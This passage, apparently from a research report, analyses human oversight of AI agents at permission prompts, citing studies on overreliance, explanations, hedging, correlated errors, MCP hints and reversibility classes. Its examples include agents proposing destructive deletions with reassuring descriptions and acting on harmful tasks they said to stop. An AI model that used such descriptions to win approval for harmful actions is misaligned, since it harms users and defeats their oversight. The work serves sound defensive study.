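Suppose the researcher has plenty of time and reads the request to delete `build_cache` carefully. She reads in the description that the folder is a build cache, so she checks what matters when deleting one. She confirms that the command names the right folder, that the folder is inside her project, and that the command has no other target. She also knows that recompiling recreates intermediate files. She is right about all of this, but none of it shows whether the folder contains anything besides intermediate files.

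If the prompt had shown only the command, the person approving it might have wondered what was in the folder. Instead, she read an answer in the description before the question occurred to her. Even an attentive reader can therefore fall into overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

### How a plausible account replaces a check

People often accept a wrong result because the agent seems to have reached it in a sensible way. In the second of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people answers that Magentic-UI had produced and asked whether each was correct. Each answer came with a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Those who accepted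 a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

The three summaries covered different tasks, with only two wrong answers for each, so the tasks may account for the differences. But a sensible procedure can produce a wrong result. In the first study, the agent had to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. Its method was sound, but in six runs it couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed.

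Evidence can mislead in a similar way, because the agent selects it. One participant pointed out that a reader who follows the agent's citations retraces the agent's own research. The reader can confirm that the cited page says what the agent claims, but won't learn what the agent overlooked.

Readers also judge a description by how well it is written. The review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. It cites another in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy because a language model can write equally well about a folder it has examined and one it hasn't.

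Readers can sometimes detect a lie, but a sincere mistake may contain nothing suspicious. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) connect their participants' behaviour with truth-default theory, the idea that people assume a speaker is truthful unless something triggers doubt. About 13% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they went with the AI when they couldn't decide for themselves.

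A reassuring description also makes further checks look less worthwhile. Suppose that listing the folder's contents takes 15 seconds and would certainly reveal a mistake that would lose the reader eight hours of work. If the risk of such a mistake is one in 1,000, listing the contents saves 28.8 seconds on average, so it is worth doing. If the description persuades her that the risk is one in 5,000, she expects to save only 5.8 seconds and skips the check, even though the actual risk is still one in 1,000.

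### Checks that miss the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work when nothing signals a problem. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they had kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content, and some noticed only when something went wrong. One said that discovering a made-up citation "snapped me out of it".

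The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code in two tasks and defective code in four. In two of those four, the supplied tests failed and a comment exposed the problem. In the other two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the tests. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

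Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). They submitted faulty code in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round of tasks, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

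Most of the people who missed a defect had done some checking of their own:

| What happened in the tasks with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Participant tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
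| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect after a specific check | 26 |
| Participant fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

One task required code that added up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider how the code might be wrong. Some participants asked the agent to check its work, but an agent that has misunderstood refunds may repeat the mistake when it checks.

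After participants saw how their first-round solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They made extra checks about as often as before, in roughly 91% of tasks, but more of those checks addressed the task's requirements. Skill also seemed to matter. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference.

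A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the result is right, a user who has just caught a dangerous command may be less alert again after a few harmless ones.

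How thoroughly participants said they had checked was more informative than how confident they were. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they fixed the defect.

The 39% doesn't carry over to permission prompts. The participants were reviewing finished code, which they could run, but a user at a permission prompt can't try out a deletion to see what it removes. The success rate also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks. The researchers didn't vary the agent's explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their wording from that of the passing tests.

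### What a clearer display did to confidence

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display intended to help people find errors. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four results with this display and four with a version of the original one. Half of the results were wrong.

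The researchers measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
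| Average time on errors that participants found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7, when participants missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct results, of which they accepted 24 with the new display and 22 with the old one. Participants who missed an error were more confident that the result was right when they used the new display.

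The content of the display may explain this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. They suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

With only 12 participants, the study settles very little. The interval for accuracy is compatible with a moderate loss as well as a large gain, and the interval for time includes no effect. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and it rests on 11 missed errors with each display. Its calculation treats those answers as independent, although one person could have given several. The three studies together involved fewer than 36 people, because eight took part in both of the first two. All the participants worked for a large technology company. The results justify a larger experiment, but they aren't strong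 enough to show that clearer displays generally make people overconfident.

### When explanations help

Larger experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations reduce overreliance. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI, which was about as accurate as the participants, recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the recommended answer.

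The explanations didn't make people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation supporting its answer did worse on the beer reviews and the logic questions, but about 5% better on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's errors on book reviews were easy to spot, and that people learned to rely on it less.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran five experiments with a total of 731 people. In most of the experiments, participants had to choose the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze.

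The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort saved, since a small maze is easy to solve anyway, but following a highlighted line through a large one takes much less effort than finding the way out. When the AI wrote the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on its wrong answers about as much as with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

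The two sets of results are compatible because the wrong explanations differed. In the mazes, a wrong route always went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error. In the logic questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so a reader could follow an argument for a wrong answer and find it convincing. Only 2% of the participants who answered these questions said they had used the arguments to check the AI's reasoning.

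The description "Delete build cache to free disk space; the next build will recreate it" is like one of those arguments. It gives a good reason for deleting a build cache, and nothing in it conflicts with the facts on the screen. A list of the folder's files would be more like the highlighted route, because the researcher could notice the sensor readings.

Written explanations seemed to help people judge a language model's plans in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Thirty participants accepted or rejected plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. Participants judged an average of 1.52 out of two plans correctly without an explanation and 1.76 with one.

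But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and included the verdict. One example begins "This plan is wrong because" and then names the steps that the robot missed. Participants who were given explanations read the verdict before they decided, while the others decided without it. The improvement therefore shows that people judge plans better when told the right answer, and even then they misjudged about 12% of the plans. An agent that hasn't detected the error in its plan can't provide this kind of explanation.

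Holding back the model's answer may help people think for themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions it got right, but not significantly more accurate on the 76 it got wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the AI's recommendation only after the person has given an initial answer, although this takes more time. Having to say first what was in `build_cache` would have made the researcher look or admit that she didn't know.

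### Stated uncertainty

An agent could also state how sure it is. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), earlier research found that expressions of uncertainty in an AI's wording help reduce overreliance. This can help people catch errors only if the wording becomes more cautious when the model is more likely to be wrong, and readers interpret it correctly.

Readers sometimes infer certainty from features of a text, such as its length, that are weak evidence of its accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same is true of permission prompts, adding a sentence of justification could make a request more convincing without making it easier to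 judge.

Numerical confidence is harder to misread, and some people apply a cut-off to it. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 90 of the participants whose comments they analysed mentioned the AI's confidence score, and about a quarter of these were more inclined to trust the AI when the score was above a certain level. The scores were informative, since seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of 50 reviews fell in the half where it was less confident.

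Bansal and colleagues tested a form of hedging in which the AI, when its confidence was low, showed the case for the other answer as well as for its own. People then agreed with it less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. The researchers suggest this may be because people who distrusted the AI still had to work out the right answer, and because they also had to catch the errors it made with high confidence, where nothing prompted them to look.

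Even hedges that informative would produce many false alarms at permission prompts, where harmful requests are presumably rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and the agent hedged at the rates in the review tasks (on seven-eighths of its errors and 18 of every 42 correct cases), it would hedge on about 433 requests, only about nine of them harmful. A user would soon learn to ignore the hedges. If the agent hedged only when its confidence was lower, it would hedge less often but also miss more harmful requests.

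Coding agents may not have such informative doubts. For example, if they hedged based on the final estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected, they would hedge almost as often on good work as on bad.

Hedging can't help when the agent is sincerely sure. The agent that proposed deleting `build_cache` had no doubt to report, so an honest statement of its confidence would still have reassured the researcher. Telling agents to hedge more doesn't solve this, because an agent that can't tell a dangerous folder from a harmless one would hedge equally about both, and readers would become more suspicious of true and false descriptions alike.

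Even an agent that is sure can report what it has and has not examined. In the build cache case, the agent could truthfully have said "I have not listed the contents of this folder", and the harness could have confirmed this from the record of tool calls. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, two participants used the listed assumptions to find errors. Another participant ranked the list of requirements and assumptions above the other two summaries because only the list showed what the agent had been unable to find.

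## How the agent's errors and the reader's errors combine

How much damage an agent does depends on how often the agent and its user each fail, and on whether they fail on the same requests. An agent that overlooks some dangers can still be safe to use if its user catches them, and a careless user is at little risk if the agent rarely proposes anything harmful.

### Counting the harmful actions that run

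Suppose an agent sends its user *N* harmful requests. It flags a share *q* of them as risky and describes the rest as safe. The user approves a share *a*₁ of the flagged harmful requests and a share *a*₂ of the unflagged ones. She therefore approves *N* × *q* × *a*₁ requests of the first kind and *N* × (1 − *q*) × *a*₂ of the second, so the number of harmful actions that run is

*N* × [*q* × *a*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *a*₂].

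The part in square brackets is the unsafe approval rate. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses an equation of the same form for people who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. The equation requires no assumption about how the software influences the reader, because it uses separate reader error rates for cases where the software succeeds and cases where it fails.

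The inputs in the following example are illustrative. In the course of its work, an agent considers 20 harmful actions. It recognises the danger in 12 of them and drops 9 of those. It proposes the other 3 with a warning, and it proposes the 8 whose danger it missed with a description that says they are safe. Of these 11 requests, the user approves 30% of the flagged ones and 86% of the unflagged ones, so

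3 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.86 ≈ 7.8

harmful actions run.

The 30% is a guess. The 86% comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and may be too high for people protecting their own work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts, depending on how the study set up their permissions. If *a*₂ were 50%, about 4.9 harmful actions would run.

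### Why the remaining harmful requests mostly look safe

If the agent had dropped none of the 12 actions it recognised as harmful, about 10.5 harmful actions would have run instead of 7.8. Dropping some of them reduces harm, but it also raises the share of harmful requests that arrive with a reassuring description from 8 of 20 (40%) to 8 of 11 (73%). This is a selection effect, because the agent removes only dangers it recognises, so most of the harmful requests that reach the user are ones it missed.

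The unsafe approval rate rises too, from 52% to 71%, because the requests the agent dropped were the ones the user was most likely to refuse. A company that judged its approval process by this rate alone would conclude that the more careful agent had made things worse.

Shang and colleagues' results for five frontier models show the same pattern. When there was no safe way to do what the user asked, the models failed to recognise the risk in 21% to 38% of cases, but those cases produced about 48% to 74% of the unsafe actions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they made up 38% of all cases and about 74% of the unsafe actions, almost exactly as in the invented example.

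The effect is weaker when agents ignore their own judgement. *SEAM* (2026) asked models that operate a computer through its screen whether to stop or proceed with harmful tasks, and compared each answer with what the same model did when given the task to carry out. Across five combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models acted on 75% to 95% of the tasks they said to proceed with, and on 16% to 68% of those they said to stop. The tasks they said to proceed with made up 3% to 38% of all the harmful tasks and 12% to 47% of those they acted on, so most of the harmful actions were on tasks the model had said to stop.

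### Why it is reasonable to trust a "safe" label

Most of what an agent proposes is harmless. Suppose the user also receives 1,000 harmless requests, of which the agent flags 50.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| Described as safe | 8 | 950 | 958 |
| Total | 11 | 1,000 | 1,011 |

The description "safe" is right for 950 of 958 requests, or 99.2%, so a user who trusts it will almost always be right. Checking all 958 at 30 seconds each would take about eight hours, or an hour for each harmful request, even if the checks caught every one.

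But the agent also labels 8 of the 11 harmful requests "safe". When harmful requests are rare, a "safe" label is nearly always correct, however poor the agent is at recognising danger. An agent that called all 1,011 requests safe without examining any of them would be right 98.9% of the time. So a user's good experience with the label is very weak evidence that the agent will warn her about a harmful request.

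She could do better by checking the requests that could cause the largest losses. If 60 of the requests were deletions, including 6 of the 8 mislabelled ones, checking only the deletions would take half an hour.

### Shared and independent errors

Checking helps only if the reader uses information that the agent's mistake has not affected. A reader who relies on the description of `build_cache` repeats the agent's error, but could catch it by looking at a list of the files.

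Estimates of how well people and AI work together sometimes assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. For example, *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%. It multiplies the two miss rates, 20% and 30%, and concludes that together they will miss only 6% of hazards. But if the assistant missed everything the researcher missed, the figure would be 20%, the same as for the researcher alone.

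Two reviewers can share errors even if they never communicate, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose that half of all harmful requests are easy to recognise, and that the agent misses 10% of these and the person 20%. Of the hard half, the agent misses 70% and the person 80%. Their average miss rates are 40% and 50%, so if their errors were independent overall, both would miss 20% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent only within each half, both miss 2% of the easy requests and 56% of the hard ones, which is 29% overall. The extra 9 percentage points are the covariance of the two miss rates, a term that Strigini and colleagues include in their model of a reader who works separately from the software.

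In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have missed about 100.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams also make correlated mistakes, even when they work independently. It argues that a human reviewer is still useful, because people and models learn in different ways and so tend to fail on different cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It gave 416 people and two models 3,957 questions, most of them related to AI safety. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between the two models.

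Much of this advantage disappeared when people saw a model's suggestions. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three people without AI help gave the right answer 36.7% of the time. Groups that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each, were right 20.6% of the time. In a second kind of help, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers. On questions Gemini got wrong, groups were right 21.8% of the time with this help and 36.2% without it. People did better with help when the model was right, so the loss was hidden in their overall accuracy, which changed by no more than two percentage points. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect.

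A missing warning can also mislead. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 people who read breast X-rays with the marking software and 19 others who read the same X-rays without it. When the software had left a cancer unmarked, readers who used it made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. After the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, the figures were 33% and 54%. The software was meant only to point out areas worth examining, but it marked so many healthy areas that the absence of a mark was informative, and Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on that absence could be rational.

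The researchers had deliberately chosen X-rays on which the software did badly, so it missed 20 of the 30 cancers. Readers with the software caught 52% of the cancers, and readers without it caught 68%. The comparison is imperfect, since the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. In an earlier trial with more typical X-rays, the software missed about 30% of cancers and had no significant effect on how many the readers caught. An agent that drops the actions it recognises as dangerous leaves its reviewer with something like the harder set of X-rays, because the harmful requests that remain are mostly ones whose danger it missed.

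A reader can also give too much weight to her agreement with the agent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence and her own as independent when they overlap, and so counts the shared part twice. Suppose that four in five large folders in a project are disposable, and that a name like `build_cache` is ten times as common among disposable folders as among others. Seeing that name raises the odds that a folder is disposable from 4:1 to 40:1, which leaves a 2.4% risk that it is not. If the agent looked only at the name, its description should not change the reader's estimate. But if she counts the description as a second piece of evidence of the same strength, she arrives at odds of 400:1 and puts the risk at 0.25%.

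### Which improvement prevents the most harm

The next table starts from the 11 harmful requests in the example and changes the inputs.

| Change | *q* | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 30% | 86% | 7.8 |
| User refuses every flagged harmful request | 27% | 0% | 86% | 6.9 |
| Agent flags 4 of the 8 it had called safe | 64% | 30% | 86% | 5.5 |
| User approves half as many unflagged harmful requests | 27% | 30% | 43% | 4.3 |
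| Both of the previous two changes | 64% | 30% | 43% | 3.8 |

Perfect caution about flagged requests prevents less than one harmful action, because only three harmful requests carry a flag. Halving *a*₂ through better scrutiny of unflagged requests prevents the most, but it may be much harder than the other changes.

Each additional harmful request that the agent flags prevents *a*₂ − *a*₁ harmful actions on average, or 0.56 here. Strigini and colleagues call this difference the importance index. It is zero if the user treats flagged and unflagged requests alike, in which case flagging more harmful requests doesn't prevent any harmful actions. Even if the agent flagged all 11 harmful requests, an average of 3.3 would still run unless the user became more careful about flagged requests.

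Improving the agent's average recognition of dangers may also achieve little. In a numerical example by Strigini and colleagues, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. If the software misses a tenth as many easy cancers as before, the share of all cancers that readers miss falls only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, because readers depend much more on the software for those. This suggests focusing on improving an agent's recognition of dangers that users are unlikely to notice themselves.

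More warnings can also make each one less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many actions the system sends them, but it includes no experiment with people. If the agent in the example flagged four more harmful requests but also hundreds more harmless ones, the user might start to ignore the flags. The benefit would disappear if she approved 62% of flagged harmful requests instead of 30%.

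Evidence separate from the agent's description can lower *a*₂. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, reviewers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of harmful requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events approved 32.5%. If such evidence reduced *a*₂ in the same proportion, about 5.0 harmful actions would run in the example instead of 7.8. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 87.5%. An equal drop in the example would mean about 40 more refusals among the 950 harmless requests described as safe. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the reviewers had more reason to be suspicious than most users do.

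### What descriptions are still good for

In the example, removing the agent's descriptions would reduce harm only if the user then approved fewer than 71% of the harmful requests. That is possible, since most of the harmful requests come with a reassuring description, but she would also lose the agent's warnings, which are useful even though most are false alarms. About one in 18 flagged requests is harmful, compared with one in 120 of the others. If she has time to check 53 requests, the flagged ones will include 3 harmful actions, while 53 chosen at random would include 0.6 on average.

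A description can also help the user notice that the agent has misunderstood her instructions, because she knows what she asked for without relying on the agent. If 3 of the 8 unflagged harmful requests came from misunderstood instructions and she approved only half of those 3, 6.7 harmful actions would run instead of 7.8. In the `build_cache` case, the agent understood the request but misunderstood the folder, so comparing its description with her instructions would not have revealed the mistake.

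## Requests that state consequences in fixed fields

The request to delete `build_cache` put a target, a purpose and a promise of recovery into one sentence. It left out how much the folder held and whether the agent had looked inside, but a reader wouldn't notice the gaps because the sentence reads as complete. A structured request replaces the sentence with fixed fields, one for each fact, so an omission leaves a visible blank. The harness can also fill in some of the fields without relying on the agent's understanding of the task.

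### Which facts get a field

Two obvious fields are the exact action and its target. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting tools to agents, already recommends something similar. It advises applications to show users a tool's inputs before calling it, partly to prevent accidental leaks (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

Scope and reversibility need separate fields because they can vary independently. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios for testing when agents should ask, defines scope as whether the user asked for this action or for something narrower. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. Moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently may both fit what the user asked for, but only the first is easy to undo. Scope can also mean how much an action affects, such as how many files, and a request should state that too.

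If an action will send data off the computer, the person approving it needs to know more than the name of the tool. For a disclosure, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists the exact data fields, the recipient, the channel, the purpose and the operation that discloses them. "Send the customer file to the agency" identifies the recipient but little else. Listing the file's columns would show, for example, that it contained phone numbers.

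Other proposed fields repeat the user's original restriction, link each claim to evidence, and state what nobody has checked. *DelegationBench* shows why unknown facts need their own field. A prompt that offers only Yes and No can settle a question of permission, such as whether an agent may delete a file permanently, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as which of two files named `final_report.pdf` the user means. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and the majority chose the missing-fact label in only 8 of the 12 scenarios that the researchers had designed to lack a fact. People may therefore overlook a missing fact unless a field points it out.

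Little research has tested any of these fields with users. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found mid-task approval prompts in 15 production systems but in only 5 academic papers.

### The Model Context Protocol's hints

The most widely available structured information about consequences is a set of true-or-false labels that the Model Context Protocol calls hints. The developer of a server, the program that offers tools to the agent, can attach these hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post by the standard's maintainers, explains what each hint means and gives its default value.

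| Hint | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can it delete or overwrite things as well as add them? | Yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it interact with outside people or services? | Yes |

A fourth hint, `idempotentHint`, indicates whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe. The defaults are cautious, so a harness that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as able to destroy data and reach outsiders.

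Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 194 working servers that offered at least one tool. Of these, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, which left 58.8% of the 2,766 tools unlabelled. If a harness applies the defaults strictly, an unlabelled weather lookup triggers the same approval prompt as an unlabelled deletion, which adds to the harmless prompts that people learn to ignore. If it applies them loosely, the defaults no longer provide caution. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

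The specification also requires harnesses to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page, advises programmers never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. The server's author may be dishonest or mistaken, and the protocol doesn't check whether a tool labelled read-only actually changes nothing. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a label it can't trust. The compromise lets each harness decide how much weight to give a hint, based on what it knows about the server.

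A hint doesn't depend on what the agent believes, but it is the same for every call to a tool, so `delete_file` has the same destructive hint whether the file is disposable or irreplaceable.

In the maintainers' example, a user asks an agent to clean up old files. The agent chooses `delete_file`, the destructive hint triggers a confirmation, and the harness lists what the tool is about to delete. The list, rather than the hint, gives the user something to judge. In March 2026 the maintainers knew of no harness that displayed the hints themselves in its approval prompts. A working group is considering whether some hints should be determined when the tool is called instead of fixed in advance.

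The harness usually has to request confirmation, because servers rarely do. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the destructive tools in the server code it sampled have no server-side confirmation step.

### Reversibility Classes

The hints cannot show that a tool's effects are destructive but easy to repair. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes that describe how far someone can recover from a tool call.

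| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
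| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full, through a version history or a copy made before the action.
2. The party taking the action can write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

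A log that records every change may meet the first condition but not the second. Grigorev recovered his course database only with the help of Amazon's support staff, so its deletion would count as R3, not R1. The classes describe recovery, not severity, so an R2 action can still do serious harm before anyone repairs it.

By these definitions, deleting an ordinary build cache would be R2, because a few minutes of compiling would recreate an equivalent folder. If the folder also holds the only copy of the sensor readings, the same command is R4. The agent would therefore choose the wrong class because it is mistaken about the contents. The scheme lets the harness lower some actions to R1 by saving a copy first, but a 60-gigabyte copy on the same disk would defeat the purpose of the deletion.

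Software assigns the classes by looking up each tool in a registry, without using a model. Each tool starts with the class for its broadest possible effect, and rules can assign a lower class to particular inputs. These rules have to be narrow because a database query that begins with SELECT, for example, normally only reads data but can call a function that changes something. Tools missing from the registry count as R4 unless trusted hints support a lower class. By default, the software requires approval for R2 and above, but its operators can change this. Just before each call runs, Kang and colleagues' program instead searches for a way to undo it.

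Waghmare and Sufi drafted their registry with AI assistance. It covers 536 tools from 20 servers and places 333 of the tools in R0 and 115 in R4. They found comparable hints for 481 of the tools and translated those hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the others, tools that deal with outsiders became R4, the remaining destructive tools became R3, and the rest became R1.

The translated hints differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools (24.5%), giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. All 13 comparable R2 tools differed, because no combination of hints translates into R2. For 61 tools, the two systems differed on whether the user would see a prompt. Only the hints would have required approval for 41 of these, and only the registry required it for the other 20. This comparison doesn't show which system was right.

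The registry's labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and set two aside for lack of evidence. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The registry had placed 31 of the sampled tools in R1, but only 2 tools had that rating after the review. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have observed the change.

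The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the registry's creators and, for 139 of the tools, he approved ratings in batches that an AI had proposed. This is close to how people approve actions at permission prompts, where the same procedure shows its weaknesses. At least one proposal wrongly placed a browser search tool in R0, overlooking an option that makes the tool write to a file. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the 50.7% match is neither an estimate of accuracy nor proof that the classes don't work.

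They also tested whether some labels were accurate in practice. The registry places the tool that commits changes to Git in R1 because a standard command can undo a commit. That command worked in the ordinary case, but during an unfinished merge it lost the markers that record the merge. If a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's.

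Whether closing a browser tab can be undone also depends on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored unsaved text in a more elaborate editor. A field that reads "reversible" should therefore include the undo step and the conditions under which it works.

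Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge several other limits. They derived the expected answers for their 738 checks of the registry's input rules from the rules themselves, so the checks, which all passed, show only that the software follows those rules. They chose the recovery tests to examine particular claims, so the results can't show how often recovery fails in general. They also did not measure whether the classes reduce harm in real use.

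It also gives little reason to expect fewer prompts. In 1,209 recorded harmless runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a guard that used the classes and tracked what the agent had read would have produced 1,904 approval prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that distinguished reading from writing.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Some actions look harmless until the reader knows what happened earlier in the task. In the main example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, but the agent has put raw invoice rows in the file.

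The paper proposes an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It repeats the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. It then states the combined effect just above the buttons, beginning with "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reader can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the request as a violation, so the reader still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

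A monitoring program supplies the facts and never reads the agent's account of its own actions. It records where each file came from. If the agent writes a file *z* after reading *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and *L* stands for the set of sources recorded for a file, then

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₖ).

The new file inherits all the sources of the files used to make it, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This can overstate what a file contains, but it prevents a sensitive source from being left out of the record.

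Before an action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts: "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the complete record shows a breach of the restriction, and "allowed" only if the complete record shows no breach.

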